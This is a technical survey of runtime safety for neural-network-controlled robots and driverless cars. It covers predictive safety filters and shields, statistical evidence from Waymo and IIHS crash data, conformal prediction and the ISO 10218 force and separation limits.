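The very cautious setting doubled the intended following distance of 25 metres. The balanced one added less than five metres, but its theorem guaranteed only that the gap would never fall more than 4.4 metres below the required distance. The truck did better than this guarantee in three runs, but that better performance was only observed in testing and has not been proved.

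### Planning a way out

A barrier filter needs a formula for h, which may be hard to find. A *predictive safety filter* instead checks at every step whether, after the requested command, some sequence of further commands would bring the machine to a safe state. If so, it passes on the command and stores the sequence. If not, it looks for the command closest to the requested one that can be followed by such a sequence, and if it finds none, it carries out the sequence it stored last time.

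Suppose the filter on the stopping car checks the network's command every half second. At 30 metres and 15 m/s, the network outputs a command to accelerate at 1 m/s². Half a second later the car would be 22.4 metres away at 15.5 m/s and could stop in 20.0 metres, so the filter allows it. If the network then outputs the same command again, following it would put the car 14.5 metres away at 16 m/s, and it would need 21.3 metres to stop. The filter blocks the command, and the gentlest one that still leaves enough room to stop is to brake at just over 4 m/s². The barrier filter with k = 1 would have started braking half a second earlier.

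In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved toward the wall. The filter barely changed the commands until they became dangerous, then took over part of the steering and throttle and kept the car on the track. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a similar test with a real vehicle on an oval track. Its filter slowed the vehicle before a turn that the driver was taking badly. According to a simulation, the driver's own commands would have taken the vehicle off the track. Each of the filter's calculations took about 3 milliseconds. This filter was itself learned, so its success in the test doesn't prove that it is safe in general.

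Other designs do most of the computation beforehand. Wan and colleagues describe planners that choose from a family of paths, each ending in a stop, for which engineers have already computed the reachable sets. If no new path is clear of obstacles, the robot finishes its last approved path and stands still. Because the computed sets are larger than the true ones, the planner sometimes rejects a safe path.

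A *shield* applies the same idea to a model with a limited number of states. The table of permitted commands for the stopping car can serve as a shield. At 15 m/s and 25 metres, it would replace a request to coast with full braking. Shields can also enforce the order of events, such as "never close the gripper until the hand has left". Engineers can compute shields with *reactive synthesis*, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a way to generate programs that keep responding to their surroundings.

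Developers can also use such a layer during training. Wan and colleagues describe a study in which a simulated arm learned to handle objects next to a person. The safety layer allowed a movement only if the arm could stop completely before the person could come within its range. The arm also learned its task better, because collisions no longer cut its practice short.

### What the corrections cost

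A filter's safety record means little without the robot's success rate, because a filter that always stops the robot would be perfectly safe. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured both on a real arm in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. The arm sorted blocks while a person took some of them away, picked blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into a mouth (that of a printed face in the measured runs). They set a limit for each task. In sorting, for example, the arm had to be still whenever a person could possibly reach it.

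The filter changes the arm's speed but not its path. It turns the network's next few movements into a smooth path and adds a stop at the end. Up to a thousand times a second, it computes where the arm and the person could reach before the arm stops. If the two regions do not overlap, or any contact would be gentle enough, the arm continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

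Without the filter, the networks were over the limit 56 percent of the time on average, and every run included a violation. The limit covers contacts that could happen, so a violation doesn't mean that the arm hit someone. With the filter there were no violations, and the average success rate was 80 percent, compared with 79 percent without it. A barrier filter, which steers the arm away from the person instead of braking, reduced the success rate in the sorting task to 43 percent, compared with 80 percent for braking. The detours took the arm to positions missing from the training data, and the network often could not recover.

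Braking works only if the person eventually moves out of the way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the case where an obstacle stays in the arm's path. It used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on two tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none of the 240 runs with a barrier filter. If the runs were independent and typical of future ones, we can be 95 percent confident that the collision rate with the filter is below about 1.25 percent.

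The filter's effect on task completion was less favorable. The table shows how often the arm completed its task, including runs in which it hit something.

| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and more varied training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% |
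| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The filter pushed the arm off the route that the human demonstrators had always taken, so the safety layer itself caused a distribution shift. Huang and colleagues replaced some of the usual demonstrations with ones that reached the goal by other routes, keeping the total number the same. This restored most of the lost performance, even when the new demonstrations contained no obstacles. The filter was still needed, because when they switched it off, π0.5 with the varied training hit familiar obstacles in 20 to 35 percent of runs and unfamiliar ones in 50 to 65 percent.

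The filter's safety proof holds for any network, but how useful the robot is still depends on the network. Developers who plan to add a filter should therefore train the network to handle the detours the filter will cause.

### When the measurements are wrong

The filter on the stopping car read a distance of 30 metres and braked at 1.5 m/s². Suppose the obstacle was really 25 metres away. Then h was only 6.25 metres and the correct ceiling was

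6 × (6.25/15 − 1) = −3.5 m/s².

The filter cannot detect from its inputs that a distance reading is wrong. If every reading is 5 metres too long and the network keeps commanding acceleration, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), even though the filter does each calculation correctly.

Like Miao and colleagues' correction, a *measurement-robust* filter allows for such errors by preparing for the most dangerous state that fits the reading. If engineers know that the distance may be off by up to 5 metres, the filter brakes at 3.5 m/s² when the reading is 30 metres. If the speed may also be off by 0.5 m/s, it brakes at 4.1 m/s².

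Römer and colleagues likewise include sensor delay and limits on measurement error in their calculation. Wan and colleagues describe a planner that works from camera images and adds a bound on the error of the learned perception software. That bound holds with high probability, but only near the conditions in the training data.

So the filter has the same problem with missed pedestrians as perception contracts do. A learned component can easily get back into the "simple" layer, as it did in Huang and colleagues' robot arm experiments. A neural network found the obstacle in the camera image, a depth camera measured it, and the filter drew an ellipsoid around the result. The 240 clean runs therefore tested that network as well as the filter's mathematics. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks, filters given the true positions of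 obstacles preserved more of the robot's task success than filters that worked from images, with similar or fewer collisions.

A better answer is to give the safety layer different sensors from the controller's, as on the rover. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by pairing the learned software with a simpler method that is unlikely to fail in the same way. This makes a shared blind spot less likely but can't rule one out, since fog can affect a camera and a lidar together.

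### Backups, caution and unwritten rules

These designs all need a backup that works when needed. The test car in Tempe had Volvo's emergency braking as a backup, but Uber had switched it off. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues met the first requirement by running the neural network and the safety software on separate operating systems and giving only the neural network's side internet access. But both systems ran on a single chip, so a hardware fault could still disable both.

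A backup controller can also work as designed but be wrong for the situation. The Cruise car in San Francisco was carrying out a planned fallback when it pulled over with a woman underneath, and in surgery even standing still can do harm. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, propose choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation. Having several backups also usually lets the network stay in control in more situations, because a Simplex system must limit the network to situations from which at least one backup could recover.

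Other methods also reduce excess caution. As Hu's filter learns about a person, it prepares for a narrower range of movements. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) addresses a different cause, which is that an ordinary filter makes the smallest correction now even if that leads to larger ones later. The paper's method estimates the total of all future corrections and keeps it small while still enforcing the safety condition. Both methods add something learned or estimated to the layer, which makes the layer harder to verify.

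The hardest weakness to fix is that a filter guards only against hazards that someone wrote down. A perfect collision filter would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because the cars didn't hit anything. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters for driving deal mainly with collisions, road departures and infeasible manoeuvres. The framework also checks higher-level commands, such as whether a new route would enter a restricted area or make the trip impossible to finish. This covers more hazards, but engineers still have to list them.

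For a robot arm, even "don't hit anything" needs interpretation, because the arm has to touch the cup it is picking up. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the vision-language-action model's internal attention, and the safety filter treats everything else as an obstacle. This is convenient, but it makes the safety layer rely on the network it supervises. If the model attends to the wrong object, the filter won't stop the arm from hitting that object. Language-conditioned filters let an operator state a new constraint in words, but a network has to interpret those words.

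### A monitor checked by a proof assistant

Even a simple safety layer is a program that can have bugs. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that work beside people. Rashid wrote the decision logic of a monitor in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proofs apply directly to the code that runs, so there is no separate model that might differ from it.

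The monitor takes as input the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the first three with fixed thresholds and selects an action.

| Risk level | Typical cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no person present, or person far enough away | continue |
| Warning | person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | slow down |
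| Danger | person within the stopping distance, or too much force | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems, which hold for all inputs and thresholds. The monitor selects only actions that the policy permits at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue without restriction only if the level is "safe". It always selects the mildest permitted action, so it never stops the robot when the policy would allow slowing down. Rashid also proved that an additional violation can't lower the risk level. These results rule out mistakes that a programmer could easily make, such as letting a high speed cancel out a force alarm. Rashid has run the monitor on seven invented scenarios, but not yet with a physical robot or live sensors.

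The theorems do not establish that the inputs are true. In one of the seven scenarios, nobody is present and the monitor lets the robot continue. If a camera misses a person, the monitor receives the same input and still lets the robot continue, which is fully consistent with its proofs. Rashid also assumes that the robot carries out the selected action.

The thresholds are another assumption. Suppose a person walks toward an arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm takes half a second to stop after the measurement, moving 20 centimetres toward the person in that time. The gap between them shrinks by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 metre, so the stopping distance must be at least that. If a factory sets it to half a metre, every theorem remains true, but the arm can still hit someone while moving. To prove that a threshold is large enough, engineers need a model of how the arm brakes and a limit on how fast people move.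 Römer and colleagues use both in their calculation, but they did not write their filter in a proof assistant. Engineers could combine the two kinds of proof, but the camera would still have to detect the person.

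## What can testing and statistics promise instead of proof?

Engineers can count how often a machine fails, even though nobody can prove that its camera will detect every person. They don't need a model of the network or a definition of a pedestrian to do this, and the count covers the whole machine, from the lens to the brakes. But a count can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound applies to future driving only if conditions are similar to those in which the failures were counted.

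### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean record of n miles would be a remarkable piece of luck, so we can rule out that value of p with 95 percent confidence. The largest value we can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n this gives

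p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 miles without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 miles, according to the statistical *rule of three*.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, did this calculation for road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

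3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own by then.

One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars were safe enough with respect to deaths.

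Since then, the mileage has grown 200-fold. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the RAND figure. But the RAND figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

For more common outcomes, there are enough crashes to compare. Waymo takes its human baseline from police crash records in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The table covers all 271.3 million miles and counts crashes regardless of fault. We calculated the counts from Waymo's published percentages and differences. We then calculated the intervals from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

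| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which were only 48 percent fewer than expected.

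The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents across all companies, 159 met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

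Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where it was based on two crashes. For crashes involving cyclists the ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. There were only three such crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent vehicle models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

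### Objections to the comparison

Waymo itself reports the crashes, measures the miles and publishes the comparison, so readers may want an independent check. Waymo says that federal rules require it to report crashes, that its methods have passed peer review, and that anyone can download the data. IIHS is independent, but it also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions.

Those descriptions can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read crash descriptions from every company that files them and classify which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, 18 had descriptions that didn't mention it. The IIHS researchers could have missed some serious crashes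 because of similar omissions. They may also have counted too many, since the police were involved in only 68 percent of the crashes that the researchers considered clearly reportable.

The choice of human baseline matters more than I would have guessed from the headline percentages.

In San Francisco, Waymo's human-driver baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its baseline toward the busier streets where its cars drive and raised it to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction is still 55 percent using the least favourable figure from each source, which are Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles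 and the IIHS human rate of 1.49.

Neither analysis could adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Waymo's cities also get hardly any snow, so the record provides no evidence about safety on icy roads.

In the IIHS data, 48 percent of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside to be injured. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. This means that empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

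Critics of driverless cars can misread the data too, for example by treating a tow as evidence of severe damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, but companies often tow a car with a broken sensor when a person would have driven it home.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

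The evidence on deaths is thin. The IIHS data contain no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, the chance of no fatal crash in 50 million miles is e^(−1.1), or 33 percent, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily have had the same record.

These figures don't apply to other companies, which publish little or no mileage. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate from them. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. On the streets where Waymo operates, though, police records, airbag deployments and insurance claims all indicate far fewer injury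 crashes, and none of the objections seems large enough to reverse that finding.

### Simulated traffic

Developers use simulators when they need more miles than a fleet can drive. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver.

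A simulator can also generate new traffic, but serious events are as rare there as on the road if the traffic is realistic. *Importance sampling* gets around this by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a fifth of those cases. An ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 encounters to produce one crash. If the simulator makes the manoeuvre happen in one encounter out of ten, 1,000 encounters produce about 20 crashes. Each counts only as 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001 of a crash, so the estimate is

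20 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.000002 crashes per encounter,

which is the correct rate, from a five-hundredth of the simulated driving that one crash would otherwise take.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test Autoware, an open-source driving program. They simulated the University of Michigan's test track, including its roundabouts and junctions, and trained the surrounding cars to make difficult moves at bad moments. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

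In a separate test of 14 driving skills, Autoware passed six. It hit nobody in 50 cases where someone used a crosswalk, but had a collision in 79 percent of cases where someone crossed elsewhere. The simulation also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and Autoware's developers then fixed it. Autoware is a research platform and may well be less capable than commercial systems, so its crash rate isn't an estimate of theirs.

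To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues ran it with only simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor. Many simulators would fail this test. But it covers only people driving among other people, so it doesn't establish how they would react to a car that stops in a roundabout for no visible reason. Liu and colleagues also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds and waiting times to compare with the simulated ones.

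Errors in the simulator cause errors in the result. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated crash rate for that manoeuvre is ten times too low. No correction can recover an event that the simulator never generates. A simulator that leaves out collisions between other road users would never include one that throws a pedestrian into the car's path, as happened in San Francisco.

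A failure rate has no meaning without a stated mix of conditions. Bensalem and colleagues define it by weighting each possible input by how often it will occur in use. Suppose a network misreads 1 percent of daytime images and 10 percent of images at dusk. If 5 percent of its images are taken at dusk, its failure rate is 1.45 percent. If a new taxi schedule raises that share to 30 percent, the rate rises to 3.7 percent, although the network is the same.

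### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* turns random simulations into a bound. Engineers choose a tolerable failure probability ε and a risk δ of being misled. If a program runs

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε)

random scenarios and none violates the requirement, they can say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most ε. With δ = 5 percent this is the rule of three again. Extra confidence is cheap, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. For ε = 1 percent, 299 runs give 95 percent confidence, and 1,375 runs reduce the risk of being misled to one in a million. Lowering ε is expensive, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

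*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this check into training. The program adjusts a network, tests it on random scenarios, and uses any failures to guide the next adjustment, until a test finds none. One result was a controller for a simulated humanoid robot. A certificate of this kind only limits falls to a share ε of scenarios drawn from the simulator, though Curcio and colleagues write that the robot never falls, whatever its starting state. They also tested published controllers trained by ordinary methods and found that these generally met no safety guarantee.

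Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe candidate will pass by luck. If each unsafe candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing, then among 20 unsafe candidates the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Engineers can compensate by making δ smaller for each test, which requires only a few more runs.

### Conformal prediction

The methods described so far bound how often a whole system fails, while *conformal prediction* puts a margin around each output of a network. Wan and colleagues describe running the network on cases with known outcomes, recording its errors, and using a high quantile of those errors as the margin for later predictions.

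Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers want a margin around that prediction that contains the true position 95 percent of the time.

1. They collect 99 encounters that played no part in training.
2. For each one, they measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort the 99 distances and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
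4. From then on, they draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around every prediction, and the planner keeps the car out of it.

If the next encounter comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 95 is at least 95 percent. In general, for n encounters and an allowed error rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The argument holds for any network, however it works and however good it is, but a poor network gets a wide circle.

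The 95 percent is an average over possible sets of 99 encounters and over people. The true coverage varies from set to set, and is between 91 and 98 percent for about nine sets in ten. Coverage can also differ between groups of people. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the circle could contain 99 percent of adults and only 60 percent of children and still meet the target.

A car makes many predictions on each trip, so with a 5 percent error rate per prediction, the chance of at least one error grows quickly. Engineers can instead treat a whole trip as one case, record the largest error on each of 99 trips, and use the 95th smallest as the margin. This margin holds for an entire trip with 95 percent probability, but it is wider, so the car has to keep further away from everyone.

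Wan and colleagues describe a version for requirements written in temporal logic, which measures the margin by which a movement meets its requirement. In their example, a gripper must close within 25 centimetres of a table. If a network predicts that it will close at 10 centimetres and the calibrated error is 8 centimetres, the gripper should close within 18 centimetres, so the robot may go ahead. If the network predicts 20 centimetres, the calibrated limit is 28 centimetres, and a monitor should keep the movement from starting.

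### When new cases differ from old ones

The ranking argument holds only if the new case is like the old ones. Suppose the 99 encounters were all on dry days, and rain doubles every error. In rain, a circle of 0.8 metres then works only when the dry-weather error would have been 0.4 metres or less. If 70 of the 99 errors were that small, the coverage in rain is about 70 percent, and the engineers could not tell this from the calculation.

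Using the margin can cause the same problem, because people respond to how the car drives. If a new planner relies on the 0.8-metre circle and passes people faster than the car did in the 99 encounters, more of them may hesitate or jump back, which would increase the network's errors. The engineers can collect new encounters and recalculate the margin, but the new margin changes the car's driving again.

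Hu's driving experiment avoided part of this circularity by testing the complete system, with the safety filter switched on, against a simulated person who tries to get hit. The lower bound of 99.21 percent on the safety rate therefore accounts for how the simulated person reacts to the filter, but it applies to real roads only if real people react the same way.

Statisticians can relax the assumption in several ways, such as weighting the calibration cases. If 19 of the 99 encounters took place in rain, engineers can give those more weight on a wet day. This requires knowing how much more common each condition has become, and it can't help with snow if none of the 99 encounters involved it.

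Another way is to allow for a limited shift. If the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between the old conditions and the new, coverage falls by at most 2 points. Taking the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th then keeps coverage at 95 percent, but the 2-point limit is difficult to justify.

A third method adjusts the margin during use. The car checks two seconds later whether the pedestrian stayed inside the circle. If not, it widens the margin by 19 centimetres, and otherwise it narrows the margin by 1 centimetre. As long as the margin stays within a fixed range, misses must settle at one in 20, because the widenings and narrowings balance only at that rate. This works even if the weather, the people or the car's own behaviour change. But it controls only the long-run average. Misses may cluster just after the rain starts, and the car widens its margin only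 after somebody has left the circle.

### After a software update

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same for all n miles, but a software update can change p. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no miles. Waymo still pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that most of the miles are recent. The last point is broadly right, since more than a third of the miles in the four cities where Waymo has operated longest date from the first half of 2026.

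That is about 15 million miles a month. Suppose a company with such a fleet replaced its software every month and wanted to judge each version on its own record.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers in 15 million miles | What one month could show |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 57 crashes | At Waymo's usual rate of about 10 crashes, clearly better than human drivers |
| Serious injury or death | 3 crashes | With none at all, just about as good as human drivers |
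| Death, at the national rate | 0.16 deaths | With none at all, no more than 18 times the human rate |

So a company can quickly rebuild its evidence about ordinary injuries after an update, but not its evidence about deaths.

Even if the new version rarely behaves differently from the old one, the old evidence may support only a weak bound on the new version's failure rate. If the versions behave differently in a share s of miles, the new failure rate can exceed the old one by at most s. Suppose the old version causes at most one death per 100 million miles, and the two versions differ in one mile in 10,000. The bound for the new version is then about one death per 10,000 miles, which is too weak to be useful. To get a better bound, engineers have to examine the miles where the versions differ and show that the new behaviour is safe there, which means relying again on simulation and its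 assumptions.

The pooled record is still useful evidence of how the company develops and releases software. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 1.75 per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that a year of updates made the cars worse. A company that has released many good versions will probably release another, but the next one could be bad. If a new version had twice the national death rate, a fleet driving 15 million miles a month would have about one death every three months, and a single death would not be enough to show that the version was bad, because it could be chance.

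## What changes when the robot has to touch people?

The safety layers for cars and arms mostly work by keeping the machine away from people and stopping it when the situation is uncertain. This approach fails when the robot's job requires contact. An arm that feeds someone who can't hold a fork has to touch their mouth, so a filter that kept it at a distance would also keep it from feeding them. Stopping can do harm too. A humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto somebody. A surgical tool that stops halfway through cutting a blood vessel leaves the patient bleeding, and one that freezes while holding tissue may tear it when the patient next breathes.

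### Keeping a distance

Factories have worked on a milder version of this problem for years. Their main robot safety standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and its current edition dates from 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares that edition with the one from 2011. The 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave little detail on any of them. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied formulas and limits in 2016, and the 2025 edition incorporates it.

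One of the four ways is *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure how far away the person is, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be standing still before the person could reach it. The formula for the distance is now a binding part of the standard. In its simplified form, it is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C.

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system needs to react, a is the robot's braking rate, and T_s = v_r/a is its braking time. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the next two together are how far the robot travels. C covers measurement errors and a hand that reaches in ahead of the body.

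Yang and colleagues work through an invented example. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². With C = 0.33 metres, the distance is

1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 metres.

With the other numbers unchanged, the distance depends on the robot's speed as follows.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
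| 1.0 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 | 3.65 |

If a workstation leaves only 1.5 metres between this robot and a person, the robot may move at no more than 0.72 m/s. Within 65 centimetres, the formula requires the robot to stop, so a robot that relies on this protection can't hand anything to a person.

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance at 1 m/s. Yang and colleagues include the neural network's computing time in the reaction time, which is right if the network has to detect the person. If a separate monitor with its own sensor stops the arm, the network's computing time doesn't affect the required distance, so the arm needs no more room with a slow vision-language-action model than with a fast one.

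Robots that stop whenever someone comes close get little done. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people walking to simulate an arm moving parts near them for just over four hours. The arm finished 41 laps when it could only slow down or stop on its planned path, and 994 when a barrier filter let it leave the path to keep its distance. But with the filter it strayed far from the path, and in a real factory an arm doing this could hit fixed equipment. A third controller, which limited the detours, had a mean path error 63 percent smaller than with the barrier filter alone.

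Parma and colleagues' barrier function predicts the smallest gap that would occur between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, assuming the person's acceleration stays constant until the arm stops. People's acceleration can change in that time, and they rely on a fixed margin of 25 centimetres to allow for this.

### Limiting the force

*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision shouldn't hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the soft tissue. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the spring holds the energy that the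 collision has taken out of the motion:

F²/(2k) = ½ × μ × v², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

If the force must not exceed F_max, the speed must not exceed

v_max = F_max/√(k × μ).

In one example, a robot arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg hits somebody's forearm. The specification uses 2 kg for the forearm, more than it weighs, because part of the upper arm moves with it. The reduced mass μ is then about 1.47 kg. If the tissue's stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the force limit for a short blow is 320 newtons, the robot may move at up to about 1.3 m/s.

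If the forearm is lying against a table, it can't give way. The person's mass is then effectively infinite, so μ rises to the full 5.5 kg. The limit for sustained pressing is also half the limit for a short blow. Together, these changes lower the permitted speed to 0.34 m/s. The specification halves the force limit but still treats the arm as free to recoil, which gives 0.66 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that the specification may underestimate the danger to trapped necks, arms and hands.

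They also calculated speed limits for a real arm, the Franka Emika Panda, with nothing in its gripper. For short blows, the average limits were 2.2 m/s for a hand, 1.5 m/s for a chest and 0.22 m/s for a face. If the robot cannot tell which part of the body it might hit, it must always stay within the face limit. If it also has to allow for trapping, and uses the specification's rough estimate of the robot's mass, the limit falls to 0.10 m/s. At that speed, moving a cup across a one-metre table takes ten seconds. Good perception can therefore let such a robot move more than ten times as fast, but the protection then depends on a camera and probably on a network that recognises faces.

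The 2025 edition keeps the force and pressure limits of 2016. It lists them for 29 regions of the body in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to it. It newly requires the company installing the robot to measure the actual forces and pressures of contact. It also applies approval for work near people to the whole application rather than the robot alone, because a gentle arm may be carrying a sharp part.

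The pain thresholds come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which 100 healthy adults reported when slowly increasing pressure began to hurt. Those volunteers represent factory workers reasonably well, but they are a poor stand-in for the people a care robot would lift, such as an 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones. The limits also concern collisions. Zanella and colleagues point out that current standards give little attention to prolonged contact, as when a robot guides someone's arm or helps carry a load, where the harm may be a strained joint rather than a bruise.

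### A knife in the gripper

Like a safety filter, separation monitoring and force limiting need no information about the learned policy. Separation monitoring uses distances and speeds, and force limiting uses masses, stiffness and speed. These two protections are the right starting point for anyone who puts a learned policy on a robot arm near people.

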